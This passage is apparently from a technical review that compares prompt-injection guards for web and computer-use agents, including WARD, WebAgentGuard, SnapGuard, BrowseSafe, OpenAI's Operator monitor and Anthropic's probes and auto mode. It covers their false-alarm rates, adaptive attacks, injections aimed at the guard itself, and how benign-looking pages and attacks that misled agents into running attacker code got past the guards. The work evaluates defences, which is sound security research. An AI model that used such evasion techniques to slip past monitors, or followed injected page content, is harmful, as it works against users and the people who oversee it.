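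If the guard only asks the user whether to proceed, the share of attacks it stops is its recall multiplied by the share of flagged attacks that the user rejects. With perfect recall and a user who rejects 13.6%, the agent would still carry out 86.4% of them. Web users might reject more, because a warning that quotes a suspicious sentence is more informative than a routine request to run a command, and a good guard would show it much less often. For a user who gives an agent 20 tasks a day, the WebArena rates imply about 25 alarms a day from WebAgentGuard-8B and about one every two days from WARD-2B. Nobody has yet measured how web users respond to either guard's alarms.

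A system can also reduce repeated questions by remembering an approval. The approval should cover only the content the user saw. If it covers the whole site or the rest of the task, an attacker could exploit an approval the user gave for a harmless page. Limiting it to one unchanged page lets the agent scroll and type there without another alarm, but a new comment will trigger a new check.

### Choosing a threshold from a tolerable number of interruptions

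A developer can start from how often a false alarm may interrupt the user. Suppose the user runs 20 tasks a day, each with 9.5 steps, and will accept one false alarm in a five-day week. The agent views 950 screens in that time, so the FPR can be at most 1/950, or about 0.1%. Starting from tasks leads to a similar figure. To interrupt no more than a share q of tasks with independent alarms, the developer needs

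f ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n).

With q at 1% and n at 9.5, f again comes to about 0.1%.

The developer then runs the guard on harmless screens and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the share of alarms within the limit. With 10,000 screens and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold goes just above the 11th-highest score, so ten screens raise an alarm. A higher threshold would miss more attacks than necessary.

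An adjustable threshold requires a guard that produces a score. WARD and WebAgentGuard write a verdict in words, so a developer would have to use something else as the score, such as the probability the model assigns to the word "malicious". Neither paper reports results for this.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate also requires many harmless screens. If a guard flags one of 1,000 harmless screens, the observed rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 independent harmless screens without a single false alarm. The screens need to be independent because ten screenshots of the same page provide little more information than one.

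Even a large sample of harmless texts is a poor guide to false alarms if it comes from the wrong sources. Azov and colleagues set SALLIE's thresholds to flag no more than 0.1% of harmless texts in validation. They had 14,292 such texts, but 14,042 came from a single collection of exam questions. On the final test, the fully calibrated version for Gemma 3 flagged harmless texts at 60 times the 0.1% limit. False alarm rates depended heavily on the source of the texts.

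| SALLIE version | Source of harmless inputs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, text | Hotel reviews | 0% |
| Gemma 3, text | BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 7% |
| Gemma 3, text | Dolly, general instructions | 11% |
| Phi-3.5, images | MM-Vet | 5% |
| Phi-3.5, images | HallusionBench | 9% |
| Phi-3.5, images | LLaVA-Bench | 37% |

A developer who had tested the Gemma 3 version only on hotel reviews would have seen no problem. The shift also depends on the model, since the Phi-3.5 version flagged only 0.5% of the same harmless texts under the same rule. Assuming independent alarms, if a web guard's false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 6%, the share of 9.5-step tasks with at least one would rise from about 1% to 44%.

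A developer can measure the guard's false positive rate on the mix of harmless screens found in real use by running it for a few weeks without letting it block anything and having people review its alarms. Reviewing only the alarms takes much less work than labeling every screen, and it is enough when attacks are rare. The developer would have to repeat the check whenever the agent starts using a new site or a familiar one changes its design.

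Setting a separate threshold for each site would keep interruptions even. But WebAgentGuard-8B raised the most false alarms per step on Reddit and GitLab, so developers would be most tempted to raise the threshold there. A higher threshold would let more attacks through on the sites where attackers can most easily plant them, since any stranger can post text there for the agent to read.

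## Attackers who target the guard or adapt to it

Most published detection scores come from fixed collections of attacks that were not written to get past the guard being tested. A real attacker can respond to the guard in two ways. One is a guard-targeted injection, an instruction addressed to the guard itself. WARD and WebAgentGuard are language models that read the attacker's text, so it can mislead them just as it can mislead the agent. The other is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker tries an attack, looks at the result and revises the attack.

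### What a second attempt is worth

If a guard catches a share r of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets past it is

1 − rᵏ.

In one test, the text version of BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of injections captured from the web. By this formula, an attacker who learned nothing from failure would have a 36% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts past it, and a 97% chance with 64 attempts.

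In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues tested a guard against an attacker that learns. The guard screened each page before an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read it. After each failed attack, language models studied the agent's behaviour and revised the injection. The team ran the same 1,024 tasks with and without the guard.

| Attempts allowed | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, with guard | Reduction |
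|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original injection) | 4.00% | 1.37% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 10% |

The guard prevented two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded when the attacker had one attempt, but only a tenth when the attacker had 64 attempts. The 60% success rate after eight attempts is well above the 36% given by the formula, even though these attacks had to work on the agent as well as get past the guard. The revised attacks must have become better at evading the guard.

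The guard slowed the attacker down, raising the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting a complete failure as 64. But it also flagged 6.93% of clean pages and lowered the agent's completion of ordinary tasks from 97.85% to 91.21%. Of the attacks that required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, 194 succeeded despite the guard. In 182 of those, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

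Strong agents without a guard have the same weakness. Revising the attacks raised their success rate from 2.05% to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49% to 65.23% against GPT-5.5. A real attacker would usually see less of the agent's behaviour than the attacker in this test did, so the same number of attempts might achieve less.

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for a defence that isn't a guard. The defence turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. On a set of document tasks, fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 with this defence in place, but adaptive attacks succeeded in up to 17.8% of cases against GPT-5.4 mini and up to 10.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the defence, the corresponding rates were 100% and 98.2%.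 The defence therefore helped a great deal, but the results on fixed attacks understated the remaining risk.

### Instructions addressed to the guard

The two papers that test WebAgentGuard against injections aimed at the guard reach opposite conclusions. In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen and colleagues added one fixed instruction to the beginning or end of the HTML of attacked pages. In *WARD*, Cao and colleagues used a different text and placed it in the HTML, the screenshot or both. The table compares recall for WebAgentGuard-8B when the text was in the HTML.

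| Test set | Tested by | Recall without the added text | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Chen and colleagues | 93.7% | 90.2% to 96.4% |
| VPI-Bench | Chen and colleagues | 87.6% | 100% |
| EIA | Cao and colleagues | 84.7% | 26.8% |
| VPI-Bench | Cao and colleagues | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| WARD-Test | Cao and colleagues | 85.2% | 22.9% |

The results most likely differ because the two teams used different text. Chen and colleagues used an open command to the guard, which they suggest is itself a strong sign of an attack. This would explain why recall on VPI-Bench rose to 100%. Cao and colleagues used less obvious text because their preliminary experiments suggested that it is harder for guards to detect. Both sets of results can be correct, but attackers can choose their text, so the lower figures better indicate how well WebAgentGuard would withstand attacks.

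The damage also depends on where the added text appears, and the effect is hard to predict. On WARD-Test, WebAgentGuard-8B caught 76.1% of attacks when the text was in both the HTML and the screenshot, far more than when it was only in the HTML. On PopUp, it caught 35.6% when the text was in both and 54.8% when it was only in the HTML.

WARD had the same problem at first. After training on ordinary attacks only, the 2B version caught every attack in VPI-Bench, but its recall fell to 17.3% when Cao and colleagues added text aimed at the guard to both the HTML and the screenshot. The 0.8B version fell from 98.7% to 51.0% in the same test. A near-perfect score on ordinary attacks is evidently a poor predictor of whether a guard will follow instructions meant for it.

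Cao and colleagues then trained both versions on 10,500 attacked pages containing text aimed at the guard and 10,500 harmless pages. After this training, the guards caught 100% of the attacks in all five test sets, wherever the text was.

Cao and colleagues trained WARD on nine texts aimed at the guard and tested it on one new one, so that result measures its response to only one unfamiliar text. They also added no such text to the harmless training pages, so WARD could learn to treat any message to the guard as proof of an attack. This rule is sensible on most websites, but it could cause false alarms on security articles that quote these messages. The team doesn't report a false positive rate for harmless pages like these.

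A guard without a language model, such as SnapGuard, can't follow instructions, but an attacker can still look for a malicious page that it will allow.

### Training WARD against an attacker that learns

The last stage of WARD's training uses an attacker, a validator and the guard. Gemini 3 Flash serves as both the attacker and the validator. The attacker starts with a page, a user's request and a malicious goal, and writes an injection meant to serve the goal without being flagged by the guard.

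The validator then checks that the injection is a real attack, meaning that it serves the goal, appears in the intended part of the page and is strong enough to redirect an agent. Without this check, harmless text that the guard was right to allow could count as a successful attack.

Valid injections go to the guard. If the guard flags one, the attacker receives the guard's reasoning and tries again, up to five times per page. The attacker also keeps a record of what has worked on each site, and moves on once it has ten successes there. The guard then trains on the attacks it missed, mixed with harmless pages, and the attacker starts again against the updated guard. Cao and colleagues ran this cycle three times.

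The guard's reward depends on its label and on where it locates the attack (in the HTML, the screenshot, both or neither):

- 1 if the label and the location are both right
- 0.5 if only the label is right
- 0 if the label is wrong

The guard writes six answers for each page, and GRPO compares them as it did for WebAgentGuard. Suppose three answers are fully right, two are half right (the right label but the wrong location), and one misses the attack. The mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages are 0.89, −0.45 and −1.79, respectively. Training discourages the half-right answers, though less than the miss. If one answer is half right and the other five miss the attack, the half-right answer gets an advantage of 2.2 and becomes more likely. The guard therefore learns to catch a difficult attack before it learns to locate it.

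Cao and colleagues tested the result by letting the attacker try up to ten times on pages from unfamiliar sites. Before this stage of training, the attacker succeeded on 28.75% of the samples with WARD-0.8B and 21.88% with WARD-2B. Afterwards, those rates fell to 5.62% and 3.12%, and they were close to zero when the attacker had only five attempts.

All four percentages are consistent with a test of 160 samples. If so, the final figures represent nine and five successes, which are too few to show that the larger version is better. Nine in 160 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. An attack counted as a success if the injection satisfied the validator and passed the guard. No agent read the pages, so the share of attacks that would have caused harm could be lower.

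The same attack generator, Gemini 3 Flash, produced both the training attacks and the test attacks. WARD may therefore have learned how that model tends to disguise an instruction, and another attacker would do it differently. Cao and colleagues respond that no established benchmark existed for adaptive attacks on web pages. They add that the test used new sites and gave the attacker twice as many attempts as in training, and that the attacker writes for each page instead of filling in templates.

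These points make it unlikely that WARD had just memorised its training attacks. They don't answer the objection about habits, because habits could carry over to any site. The training and the test also used the same validator, which rejected text that seemed nearly harmless. The ordinary-looking notices that later defeated WARD would probably have failed this check, in which case neither the training nor the test could have included them.

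### A different attacker, without images

In a second test, Cao and colleagues used an attack from outside their own framework, taken from *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing defences against injections in text. In this attack, a language model rewrites each injection several times, based on how the defence responds. The tasks include answering questions, summarising documents and completing code. The table gives average attack success rates over 13 datasets, with 1,700 samples in the WARD test.

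| Defence | Unrevised injection | Adaptive attack | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 99% | Geng and colleagues |
| PromptArmor | 50% | 92% | Geng and colleagues |
| PromptGuard | 30% | 92% | Geng and colleagues |
| DataSentinel | 26% | 45% | Geng and colleagues |
| Attention-Tracker | 0% | 1% | Geng and colleagues |
| WARD-0.8B | – | 3.2% | Cao and colleagues |
| WARD-2B | – | 3.1% | Cao and colleagues |

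WARD's 3% is more persuasive than its results against the attacker it was trained against, because this test used a different attacker and different subject matter. But Cao and colleagues left out the screenshot and gave WARD only the text, as if it came from a web page, so the result is no evidence about attacks that WARD has to read from an image.

The comparison with the other defences may also be uneven, because WARD may have faced a different attacker. Cao and colleagues seem to have taken their figures for PromptArmor, PromptGuard and DataSentinel from Geng and colleagues' earlier paper, since the two sets match on every dataset. Geng and colleagues used the small model Qwen3-4B as the attacker, while Cao and colleagues say they used GPT-5.1. If WARD did face the stronger attacker, its lead is more impressive than the table suggests.

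A bigger gap is that Cao and colleagues report neither WARD's false positive rate nor its effect on ordinary tasks. Attention-Tracker, which looks for injections in a model's attention weights, had an even lower attack success rate than WARD, about 1%, but it blocked so many harmless texts that the average score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.74 to 0.15. The test texts are also very different from the web pages WARD was trained on, so its low attack success rate could reflect good detection, a tendency to flag unfamiliar text, or both.

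Geng and colleagues also tested injections that fit the user's task, in which the attacker plants a false answer to the user's question in the documents. These attacks succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, 82% with PromptArmor, 74% with PromptGuard and 44% with DataSentinel. The injected text may contain no instruction, so a detector would have to know which statements are true. The invented bicycle listings that WARD allowed are a web version of the same problem, and an attacker whose commands keep failing could switch to false information.

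### Adaptive attacks on what the agent sees

The November 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues at the University of Utah is the closest thing to an independent adaptive test of image guards. Their attacker knew what each guard takes as input and how it decides, but didn't have its weights. A language model revised a pop-up's wording and some of its appearance over up to ten rounds, while the user's task and the harmful act stayed fixed. The team then ran the agent three more times on each selected page.

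| Defence | Harmful act completed, web agent: fixed → adaptive | Harmful act completed, computer-use agent: fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier that never raised an alarm on the fixed pages | 89.3 → 95.6% | 92.0 → 96.9% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0 → 92.0% | 91.5 → 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 → 80.6% | 24.3 → 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4 → 74.1% | 60.9 → 88.3% |

The first row is a useful baseline. Its classifier hadn't been stopping anything, yet attack success still rose by five or six points, presumably because the revised pages were more persuasive to the agent. WARD's rise was similar, at about five points, and it had already missed nearly all of these attacks, so the rise is not evidence that the attacker learned to evade it. SnapGuard, by contrast, had stopped most of the fixed attacks and lost most of that protection when the pages were revised.

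Unlike the others, DeAction checks each action the agent proposes against the user's request, using the current screenshot and a summary of the run so far. It held up best with the web agent, where adaptation added only four points, but it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs. With the computer-use agent, it raised alarms in only 5 of 60 harmless runs but was much more vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

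An attacker may not need access to the target agent. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked against one model and tested them unchanged on agents running two others, Gemma 4 12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The attacks succeeded in more than 80% of runs for every combination of defence, model and agent type. The pages that had beaten SnapGuard succeeded against the Gemma web agent 91.3% of the time, with or without the guard.

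Zhang and colleagues point out that their rates are not upper bounds, because the attacker had only one short search per page. The agents ran on fairly small open models, so a stronger agent might ignore some pages that the guard allows.

### Pixel changes and slow manipulation

None of these tests included an attacker who makes near-invisible pixel changes. Zhang and colleagues treat such changes as out of scope, as do Zhang, Baroian and colleagues. The adaptive tests in *BrowseSafe++* and *PIArena* use text. Cao and colleagues exclude these pixel changes from WARD's aims, arguing that attacks such as WebInject are less practical than readable injections. The attacker needs access to the agent's model or a close substitute, control over how the page is displayed, and separate tuning for each page.

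Having to tune the attack to each page is a real obstacle, especially on sites that change with every visit. Getting access to the model is easier when the agent runs on open weights. WARD-2B's weights are also public, so an attacker could in principle search for an image that affects the agent without triggering the guard. How WARD would respond to such an image is unknown. SnapGuard catches some pixel attacks, but not reliably.

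Slow manipulation is another gap, because WARD and WebAgentGuard judge one page at a time and keep no record of earlier pages. A series of pages could lead the agent away from the user's request in small steps that each look reasonable given that request. The main test sets can't measure this because they only score verdicts on single pages. Even in BrowseSafe++, only 72 of the 38,675 attacked pages are labeled "cross-page placement".

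A guard could keep a history, as DeAction does, and compare the agent's course with the user's request. But long tasks often involve legitimate detours, which the guard would need to distinguish from those caused by an attack. DeAction's alarms on harmless runs suggest this is difficult, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test how much the history contributed to those alarms.

### What a robustness test has to report

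A success rate for adaptive attacks means little without the number of attempts. For the guard in *BrowseSafe++*, the rate is 1.37% with one attempt and 84.18% with 64. The most useful result is therefore a series of rates for increasing numbers of attempts, which also shows whether the attacker was still improving when the test stopped. How many attempts a test should allow depends on the guard. If its weights are public, an attacker can practise on a private copy without limit, so a test that allows only ten attempts is hard to justify.

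A test also has to state what the attacker knew and could observe, so that readers can judge how a better-informed attacker might do. *Render Before Reading* is unusually clear about this. The attackers could query the system freely but had no access to the model's weights and weren't told how it turned text into pictures. They included two automated attackers and seven experts. The experts spent a total of 144 hours on the system, at a cost of about $20,000, and could see the agent's replies and tool use.

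| Adaptive test | Attempts | What the attacker knew or saw | False alarms for the same guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, own framework | 10 | The guard's verdicts and reasoning | About 0.25% of WebArena steps |
| Cao and colleagues, PIArena attack | 50 first drafts, then up to 5 rounds of revision | How the defence responded | Not reported for these texts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | The guard's inputs, decision rules and responses | WARD-2B: 0 of 60 harmless runs, 1.1% of harmless pop-ups |
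| Chen and colleagues, *BrowseSafe++* | 64 | The agent's answers and actions | 6.93% of clean pages |

The false positive rate has to come from the same threshold as the attack results. Otherwise a developer could report robustness at a strict setting and few false alarms at a lenient one, although no single setting achieves both. On the page format in the adaptive test, BrowseSafe-Guard's usual threshold flags 7.4% of harmless pages and catches about 94% of fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues also give a second threshold, which flags only 0.88% of harmless pages but catches about 84% of the fixed attacks. Their adaptive results apply to a guard that flagged about 7% of clean pages, so a developer who chose the second threshold to interrupt users less should expect adaptive attacks to succeed more often than the published 84.18% success rate, or at least sooner.

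## What companies report about guards in their own products

A company's guard usually protects a model that the same company has trained to resist injections, so a low attack success rate for the whole product doesn't show how much the guard contributed. Measuring that requires running the same attacks with the guard on and off. Usually only the company can turn it off, so most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents.

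### OpenAI's screen monitor

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a separate monitor that checked the screen while the agent worked and paused the agent when it flagged a suspected injection. When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model in May, it said the monitor took the current screenshot as input and was the primary layer of defence (OpenAI, 2025).

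Neither document lists the user's request among the monitor's inputs. If the monitor received only the screenshot, it couldn't tell whether the text in it was consistent with that request.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 injection attempts from its red-teaming sessions, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The monitor missed one. It flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from ordinary Operator use, or 0.34%. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, the monitor would interrupt about 3% of tasks with 9.5 steps. This is close to the estimate for WARD-2B on WebArena, although the screens were different.

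OpenAI also reports a precision of 90%, which can't come from the same harmless screens, because 76 correct alarms and 46 false ones would give 62%. A precision of 90% implies only about eight false alarms, so OpenAI presumably calculated it on a smaller set. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, about 3% of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

The 99% recall figure may also be too high. After a red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised its recall from 79% to 99% in a day. The ability to respond that quickly is an advantage of a separate guard. But if OpenAI used the same attacks to update and test the monitor, 79% is a better estimate of its recall on new attacks.

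OpenAI measured the agent's own resistance separately, on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The agent was susceptible in 62% of them with no mitigations, 47% with only a change to its prompt, and 23% in its final form. The newer model was susceptible in 20%, about one scenario fewer, while the monitor stayed the same. OpenAI judged that only one of the original agent's remaining failures was truly concerning, and the monitor caught that one.

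These documents don't give an attack success rate for the agent and monitor together. The agent's 23% and the monitor's 1% miss rate come from different attacks, so multiplying them wouldn't produce one.

Operator also had protections that didn't depend on detecting an attack. It was meant to ask the user before completing a purchase or sending an email. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. It refused some high-risk tasks, such as bank transactions. On email sites and certain others, it paused when the user became inactive or left the page, to make sure somebody was watching the screen.

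In March 2025, OpenAI extended the injection check to its service for developers, as an early warning of possibly malicious instructions. OpenAI's next agent, released in July, combined Operator's browser with a terminal and connections to outside data such as Google Drive. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent's safeguards as an expansion of Operator's. Some expansion was necessary because text from a connected drive may never appear on a screen, so a screenshot monitor could miss it.

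TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had few failures when attacks came directly through the chat and more when they came through tools or external content. Web agents mostly face the second kind of attack.

### Anthropic's browser classifiers

Anthropic described the guards in its Chrome extension when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context to find commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements. When they detect an attack, the system adjusts Claude's behaviour. The result therefore depends on whether the classifiers detect the attack and how the model responds to the intervention.

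Anthropic compared the extension's original safeguards with improved ones, using an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
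| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards did very little. For Opus 4.5, they lowered the attack success rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, a difference that could be chance given that each figure is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The improved safeguards prevented 80% to 86% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, depending on the model. They also mattered more than using a better model, since Sonnet 4.5 with the improved safeguards was much safer than Opus 4.5 without them.

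Anthropic improved the classifiers and the intervention at the same time, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the gain. The published rates also combine all forms of attack, so they don't show how well the classifiers detect instructions in images.

### Auto mode in the browser

By September 2026, Anthropic was using two kinds of guard in its agent products. Prompt injection probes check what the agent's tools return, such as the contents of a page, before the model acts on it. The second guard is a classifier that checks the model's proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous. A setting called auto mode runs both.

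Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test of auto mode in 110 browser environments. The agent ran in Anthropic's Claude Cowork product. Professional red teamers created the attacks, which the agent encountered in screenshots or in text it read from the page. Each environment allowed ten attempts.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no guards | Environments breached, no guards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Environments breached, auto mode |
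|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 0.09% | 1 |

The Decoder had similarly reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result also depended on auto mode, and the table shows that some attacks on Opus 5 succeed without it.

Zero breaches in 110 environments is compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 3% of such environments. The number of environments matters more here than the 1,100 attempts, because successes clustered in environments that were evidently much easier to attack. Without guards, Fable 5.1's 29 successes fell in only 10 environments. If they had been independent, they would have fallen in about 26.

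The red teamers also developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the newer ones. The zeros therefore show that auto mode stopped a fixed set of strong attacks. An attacker who could revise an attack after each block might do better, as attackers did against SnapGuard and BrowseSafe-Guard.

Claude Cowork always runs the probes, even with auto mode off, and Anthropic turned them off only for this test. The table therefore doesn't show how much safer turning on auto mode makes a user, or how much of the protection comes from each guard.

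Anthropic runs the extension's side panel as a Cowork session on its Max, Ultra and Team plans, so the test matches what those customers use. Enterprise customers have an older version until an administrator enables Cowork in the cloud. Anthropic still warns customers on all these plans that letting Claude act on websites carries inherent risks.

### One guard can weaken another

Most of Fable 5.1's failures in the browser test involved a different guard. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from using its strongest models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a classifier raises an alarm, an older Claude model can answer instead of Fable 5.1.

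Sessions fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, and those attempts account for 20 of the 29 successful injections. Roughly 17% of attempts with a fallback succeeded, compared with just under 1% of those without one. The single attack that got past auto mode on Fable 5 also succeeded after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

Part of this gap may come from the attacks themselves, since an injection that resembles hacking is more likely to set off the cyber classifier and may also be more dangerous. But a guard against misuse by the user can clearly send an injected page to a model that is less able to resist the injection, and a test with the misuse classifiers turned off would not have shown this.

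Anthropic checked all the successful attacks by hand and classed the scenarios as low severity.

### In computer use, the probes often add little

Anthropic also tested agents that work directly with a computer's graphical interface. The attacks came from Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that revises its attacks as it learns. Shade had 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in total. "With thinking" means the model reasons before it acts.

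| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios breached, no probes → with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, with thinking | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 → 2 |
| Fable 5, with thinking | 2.50% | 1.93% | 6 → 5 |
| Opus 5, with thinking | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 → 1 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 3.57% | 3.29% | 4 → 5 |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 → 4 |
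| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 4.86% | 1.04% | 7 → 4 |

Fable 5.1 failed in only two attempts without the probes, so this test couldn't have shown much benefit from any guard. Its low failure rate must come mainly from the model and its training. For the models that failed more often, the probes reduced successful attempts by between 8% (Opus 5) and 79% (Sonnet 5), both without thinking.

The probes worked far better for coding agents, which mostly read text. They reduced the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, and from 56.87% to 12.80% when the attacks came from a stronger version of Shade, a reduction of about 78% in both cases.

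The probes may be worse at finding instructions in screenshots than in text. Alternatively, the attacks that still fool a well-trained model on a screen may look ordinary, which would also get them past the probes. Chance also plays a part, since there were only 14 scenarios and Opus 5 without thinking was breached in more of them with the probes than without. Anthropic's results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and a separate test of the probes on screenshots would help.

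Shade, the attacker, may not have learned to evade the probes, even with 200 attempts per scenario. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. Anthropic does not report training Shade with the probes turned on for either test.

The remaining risk with safeguards on was much higher in early 2026. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card Anthropic published in February. In computer use with thinking, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so they probably also come from 14 scenarios, in which case the safeguards reduced the number of successful attacks by three.

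Fable 5.1's two breached scenarios out of 14 are a large improvement on that, though the attacker may have changed between the tests.

### Comparing models without their guards

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, built from its public attack competitions. The company selected attacks that worked on several models. It ran the Claude models without guards made to stop prompt injection, so their results mainly reflect the models' own resistance to attacks.

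Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. Computer use was its weakest area, at 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools. This model therefore most needs a guard when it uses a graphical interface, but Anthropic found no measurable benefit from the probes there.

Among the other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, so it is unclear whether Gemini's result comes from Google's training, a guard, or both.

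The benchmark omits results for models that were targets in the recent competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the reported models face attacks not designed for them.

Anthropic has released newer models since these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists prompt injection among the subjects that Fable 5.2's system card covers.

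### A zero that didn't hold

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no injection succeeded in any of the 720 runs. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

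In Rehberger's attack, the user asked the agent to summarize a web page. The agent ended up running the attacker's code, although the attack never told it to do anything harmful and each step looked like a reasonable way to do the task.

Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode has to defeat the probes and the action classifier independently, because the probes inspect what the agent receives and the classifier inspects what it proposes to do. Rehberger's attack is a reason to doubt that the two are independent. Content without a harmful command gives the probes little to detect, and an agent misled by it may propose actions that look harmless to the classifier, so the same attack can get past both.

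This attack involved code rather than images, and the sample was small, so its success rate is weak evidence about browser agents. But the attack resembles the ordinary-looking notices that defeated WARD.

### What companies and academic teams disclose

The companies and the academic teams publish different parts of the evidence. The next table compares the two companies' guards with WARD, for which Cao and colleagues published unusually complete results.

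| | Operator's monitor | Claude's probes and auto mode | WARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success with the guard on and off | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| Attempts per scenario | One fixed set of 77 attacks | 10 in the browser, 200 in computer use | Fixed sets, plus up to 10 attempts in an adaptive test |
| False alarms | 0.34% of harmless screens | Not reported with the injection results | About 0.25% of WebArena steps |
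| Delay | Not reported | Not reported with the injection results | About 2.4 seconds per step |
| Attacks in images and in page text | Screenshots only | Combined in the browser test | Separate test sets for each |
| Weights available to outsiders | No | No | Yes, for the 2B version |

The company tests have some strengths. Anthropic tested the models and software that its customers use, while Cao and colleagues attached WARD to agents running on older models. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario, far more than the ten in WARD's adaptive test. OpenAI measured false alarms on screens from ordinary use of its product, which should predict a user's experience better than WebArena's copies of websites do.

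Outsiders have much less chance of finding mistakes in the company results. Zhang and colleagues could test WARD-2B on their own pages and then retrain it. Rehberger could attack auto mode only as part of the whole product, so he could show that the product failed, but he couldn't turn off one guard at a time to see what each contributed.

Companies also make mistakes that only their own staff and contractors can notice. Gray Swan found that some runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier Claude system cards had used thinking. Anthropic disclosed the error and reported corrected results.

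The most important missing figure is auto mode's false positive rate. Readers can't properly weigh the browser result without knowing how many ordinary tasks auto mode interrupts. Anthropic could measure this by running the same 110 environments without the attacks and counting how many tasks the agent still completes.
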